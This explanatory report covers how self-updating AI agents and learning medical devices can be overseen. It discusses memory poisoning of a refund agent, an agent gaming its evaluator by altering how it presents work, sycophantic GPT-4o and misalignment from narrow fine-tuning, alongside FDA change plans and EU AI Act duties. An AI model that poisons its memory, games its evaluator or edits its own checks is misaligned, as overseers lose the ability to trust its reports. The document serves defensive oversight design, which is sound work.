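SafeEvolve prevented most of the harm but also removed useful knowledge. SecureClaw prevented about as much harm and completed more tasks than either new method. The better argument for SafeEvolve is that the agent retrieved an unsafe skill in only 13 of the 150 tasks, compared with 37 under SecureClaw. This matters because an unsafe skill that did no harm in this test could still do harm later.

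### Removing one bad memory

Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that the shop has abolished its returns deadline, and the agent saves this as a fact. By the end of the week, its memory contains these entries:

| Entry | Saved on | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monday | The returns deadline no longer applies | One customer's claim |
| B | Tuesday | For damaged parcels, ask for a photo of the label | 14 sessions |
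| C | Wednesday | Pay for late returns without asking an employee | A |
| D | Thursday | Skill: ask for a photo, confirm the order number, then pay | B and C |
| E | Friday | Parcels from Austria need a different return label | 6 sessions |

An employee discovers A on Saturday and deletes it. The agent continues to pay for late returns because C and D still contain that instruction. Searching the memory for "deadline" would not have found either entry. Restoring the previous Sunday's snapshot would remove A, C and D, but also the useful lessons in B and E. Restoring the old rules for memory would not remove C or D because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it doesn't undo what the agent has stored.

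The provenance links in the last column record what each entry came from, so the shop can follow them from A to C and then to D. It quarantines all three so the agent can't retrieve them while someone checks them. C has no other source, so the shop deletes it along with A. D is partly sound, so the shop rebuilds it from B and the official returns policy, then tests the result like any other candidate. B and E stay in use throughout.

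A link makes an entry suspect but doesn't prove it wrong. If a manager had also told the agent to pay for late returns during a postal strike, C would have a valid source as well, and the shop should correct C to mention the strike.

The software has to save these links when the agent writes each entry, because nobody can reliably work them out afterwards. It can record which memories the model retrieved, but not which ones influenced the new entry. Asking the model may miss some, while counting every retrieved memory as a source makes the number of suspect entries grow quickly. If the agent retrieves three entries at random each time it writes a new one, a bad entry in a library of 1,000 would lead, on average, to about eight suspect entries by the time the library reached 2,000, and about 60 by 4,000. Real retrieval favours similar entries, so the suspect entries would be concentrated in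 one topic, where the error would also spread faster.

The shop could save both kinds of link, check the declared sources first, and use the longer list if the fault persists. If it has no links, it can copy the current library, restore the old snapshot, and test the newer lessons before adding them back. This is slower, but it would keep B and E.

The shop also needs to know which customers the bad entries affected. At every step of their experiment, Mao and colleagues saved the whole library, the skills retrieved and the latest edits. With similar records, the shop could find every session that used A, C or D and check its refunds.

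### Who should approve the agent's changes?

There are good reasons to let an agent save some things by itself. At 200 lessons a day, employees would soon approve them without reading them, and the shop has far too few sessions to test each lesson statistically. Customers also benefit when the agent immediately remembers that they prefer store credit, and such a note is easy to delete if it's wrong.

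But the agent is badly placed to decide which changes are low-risk. One well-rated refund looked harmless to the simulated service agent. An agent might also improve its scores by changing how it presents its work to the evaluator. Lonkar warns that a candidate can alter the mechanism that later produces the evidence about it, for example by changing its output format.

Lonkar suggests letting the proposer explore freely but giving it no access to the final audit. This approach is still untested on a real agent. Logs record which cases each audit used and whether the proposer saw any results, because a revised candidate needs fresh cases. Ordinary software should enforce firm limits such as tool permissions and network access. A trained classifier can help sort proposals, but it should not be the only safeguard where a violation would be unacceptable.

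Proposing a change, evaluating it, approving it and keeping the records need to be separate jobs. Giving them to four copies of the same model would achieve little, because the copies would probably share the same blind spots. The agent that proposes changes also must not have a login that lets it edit the test cases, the library in use or the audit record. Otherwise, the shop would be relying on the agent to follow the procedure.

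The shop could divide its agent's changes like this:

| Change | Who puts it into service | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A note on one customer's preferences | The agent, immediately | Used only for that customer; expires after 90 days; can't affect who qualifies for a refund |
| A lesson, skill or prompt edit that affects all customers | An employee, in a weekly release | Provenance links; tests of the whole library; a canary |
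| A new tool | An engineer and a security reviewer | Tests of the tool and of how the agent uses it |
| Permissions, memory rules, tests or audit records | Employees only | The agent may suggest a change but can't make one |

As with the shop's other updates, the limits depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A wrong note about store credit annoys one person, whereas a wrong lesson about the returns deadline could affect every late return. Software should enforce this boundary by checking where each entry can be used, because the agent might file a general lesson as a note on one customer.

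The employee who approves the weekly release can't read 1,400 lessons carefully either. They could focus on those that mention money, deadlines or permissions, read a random sample of the rest, and rely on the library tests to catch combined effects. The shop could also have the agent propose fewer lessons, for example by requiring each one to have support from several unrelated sessions. That rule would have kept out entry A, which came from a single customer, but it would also delay a correct lesson about a problem that only one customer has reported.

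## Can changes to a learning system be approved before they are made?

The refund shop's employees can look at each week's lessons before the agent starts using them. A regulator, however, usually reviews one version of a product, which the manufacturer may later retrain or connect to new equipment. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that devices that keep learning could diverge from the version that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed, and might no longer be safe or effective. Reviewing every update would delay improvements. A regulator can instead approve in advance which changes a manufacturer may make and how it must test them.

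Most of the evidence is laws and official guidance, which describe what companies should do but not how well approving changes in advance works. The rest is one study of an update, conducted partly by the product's manufacturer, and a few counts of how many devices have plans for such changes.

### The FDA's change plans

Since a law passed in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission if the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current guidance, an August 2025 edition with the same title, keeps the three parts, which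 the 2024 text describes in detail:

1. **Description of modifications:** The manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will install the changes automatically, and whether they will differ between hospitals. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific, testable changes.
2. **Modification protocol:** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass mark beforehand and keeps the test data away from the developers. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't install the change. It may repeat the test if the cause turns out to be unrelated to the plan.
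3. **Impact assessment:** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The third part addresses a problem like the one in the sycophantic GPT-4o, whose changes had each looked beneficial separately. The protocol also compares each new version with both the original and the one before it, which helps prevent small losses from adding up. The guidance is weaker on rollback, suggesting only that manufacturers consider whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable".

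The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan can break the law, and the FDA may seize the device or seek a court order.

### A second version of a lung-scan program

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve, from the company Imvaria, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, together with a plan. The update went through these steps:

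1. **Planned change:** Version 2 adds a model that considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. The FDA's guidance gives age as an example of an input that a plan might add.
2. **Training:** The developers trained the new model on the patients they had used for version 1, none of whom were in the test.
3. **Testing:** They ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 had to meet the original performance targets, and the test had to rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more in either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) or specificity (the share of other patients it correctly rules out).
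4. **Fallback:** If a patient's extra data are missing, the program uses version 1. This applied to 29 of the 300 patients.

The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, correctly identified | 34 of 83 | 37 of 83 |
| Patients without it, correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 | 191 of 217 |

Version 2 passed, but the test doesn't show that it is better. The versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the counts imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for its paired test, which would be expected if the test compared how often each version gave a positive result instead of how often each was right.

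The 10-point margin is generous for a program that found only 41% of the sick patients. A later version could miss almost a quarter of the patients that version 1 finds and stay within the margin. The developers also reused data from the patients in the study that supported version 1's authorisation. If they do this for every update, they may gradually fit the program to those 300 people. The FDA asks manufacturers how they would prevent this.

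### Changes that still need a new submission

The current edition also explains when a change still requires a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA's 2024 edition illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Fewer false alarms, with almost the same sensitivity | Predicting instability before it begins |
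| Software that analyses skin lesions | Two more smartphones with suitable cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients | The same retraining, checked against a different standard from the one in the plan |

In the first example, the retrained monitor was as accurate as before and could also predict instability, but the plan had no method for testing predictions. In the third, the plan included the change, but the manufacturer couldn't follow the agreed protocol. Changing the plan also generally requires a new submission.

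### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, and stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. The refund agent would not normally be high-risk, but an agent that screened the shop's job applicants would be.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment before release, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the technical documentation.

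Unlike in the FDA's process, the provider of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, carries out the conformity assessment itself. A company can therefore determine changes in advance without an outside body approving them.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life, including events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, while providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Six months may be too short if a rejected applicant complains later. The Act doesn't require a manifest hash for each action, so a company could keep logs and still struggle to trace a decision to an exact configuration.

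#### Later dates after the 2026 Omnibus

These rules do not apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and postponed them:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

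The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write standards for how providers can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Once the EU officially publishes those standards, regulators will presume that providers who follow them comply with the rules the standards cover.

The Act also has a grace period for older systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains how the Omnibus clarifies its scope. In general, a system already in use before the rules apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. This means companies don't have to rebuild old systems immediately, but it could also discourage useful redesigns.

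#### Who is responsible for a change?

Suppose the shop buys its applicant-screening agent from a vendor, which built it on another company's hosted model. The Act divides the work roughly as follows:

| Company | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it |
| Vendor, the system's "provider" | Assess conformity, monitor the agent in use, and reassess it after a substantial modification |
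| Shop, the "deployer" | Follow the vendor's instructions, assign people to oversee the agent, keep logs and report risks |

If the shop makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider and takes over the vendor's duties. The same happens if it uses a general office assistant to rank applicants, even if it only rewrites the instructions. If the shop builds the agent itself, it is both provider and deployer from the beginning.

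Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model normally becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification.

A shop's fine-tuning would fall far below that threshold. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the shop trains it on 5 million more, the fine-tuning uses roughly one three-millionth of the original computation. The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a small set of insecure code was enough to make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The separate rules for high-risk systems still apply, so the shop can be responsible for its modified screening agent without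 becoming the provider of a model.

### Would a plan work for an agent?

The refund shop could write a plan for one narrow change, such as replacing its model snapshot. The plan might require that the new snapshot:

- handles recorded refund requests no more than one percentage point worse than both the current and the original version;
- makes no payment above its limit in the sandbox;
- passes through a canary release before it serves every customer.

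This would cover refund decisions, but the agent also explains the law, calms angry customers and chooses which tools to use. Fibresolve gives one kind of answer, which doctors can compare with a later diagnosis. There is no similar standard for everything an agent might write or do, so the plan would leave much of the agent's behaviour untested.

Changes to other companies' tools are also hard to approve in advance. The skin-lesion software's plan can allow a new phone because the phone's camera can be checked against a written specification. The shop can specify a remote tool's inputs and outputs, but the tool's owner may change how it produces one from the other. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with many of their suppliers about the information and technical access the providers need. The shop could use such an agreement to require notice of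 changes, though a supplier of a widely used tool may refuse to negotiate with a small customer.

A hosted model fits the FDA's format worst. The shop can describe how it will test and release a new snapshot, but it can't describe the provider's data collection and retraining, which make up half of the protocol. The shop may also run out of time to test, because Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and the shop's canary would need 79 days to distinguish a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000. If the shop had to follow its plan exactly, it might have to stop using the agent when the old model is retired.

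A more realistic option is to approve limits within which the agent may change. The FDA will consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and it suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for those updates. The shop could allow weekly updates to the agent's lessons as long as they do not add tools, raise the refund limit or alter the tests. Such limits would reduce the damage from a bad lesson, but customers could still get wrong advice.

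Official work on updating agents is at an earlier stage. NIST's 2026 request for information only collects answers and sets no rules.

### Faster improvement and unforeseen results

The main argument for plans is speed. *2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that the FDA took a median of 142 days to clear an AI-enabled device in 2025. At that pace, a manufacturer that waited for each update to be cleared before submitting the next could release only two or three a year. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a surgeons' society white paper, warns that without well-designed plans, reviews could delay improvements that would help patients.

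A plan also makes a company choose its tests before seeing the results. Without one, a developer whose new model misses its accuracy target might emphasise speed instead, or find a group of patients for whom it works better.

The objection is that the regulator approves a procedure without knowing what it will produce. Tests chosen in advance catch only the faults someone thought to look for. If OpenAI had needed an approved plan in April 2025 and based it on the tests it was already using, the sycophantic GPT-4o would probably have passed. The FDA accepts part of this objection, since it believes most changes to a device's authorised medical uses would be too hard to judge beforehand.

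This objection matters more for an agent than for the lung-scan program, because an agent can change in many more ways that nobody measures. A plan could still save the shop from arguing over the same tests every time it replaces a model, but the shop would also need staged release and monitoring.

Few manufacturers have used the plans so far. Innolitics found that 30 of the 295 AI-enabled devices cleared in 2025 (10%) had an authorised plan. In a research letter covering 2023 to 2025, Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers did not use them and called this a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Low use does not necessarily mean the plans work badly. Some manufacturers may not intend to change their devices, and others may have withdrawn a plan during review, since the FDA can then authorise the device without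 it.

These counts don't show whether devices with plans improve faster or harm fewer patients. The initial evidence for many devices is also limited. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to analyse the FDA's public summaries for AI-enabled devices. Only about 10% described a prospective study, which plans its tests first and then collects new cases. If the original test missed a weakness in a device, comparing each update with the original version may miss it again.
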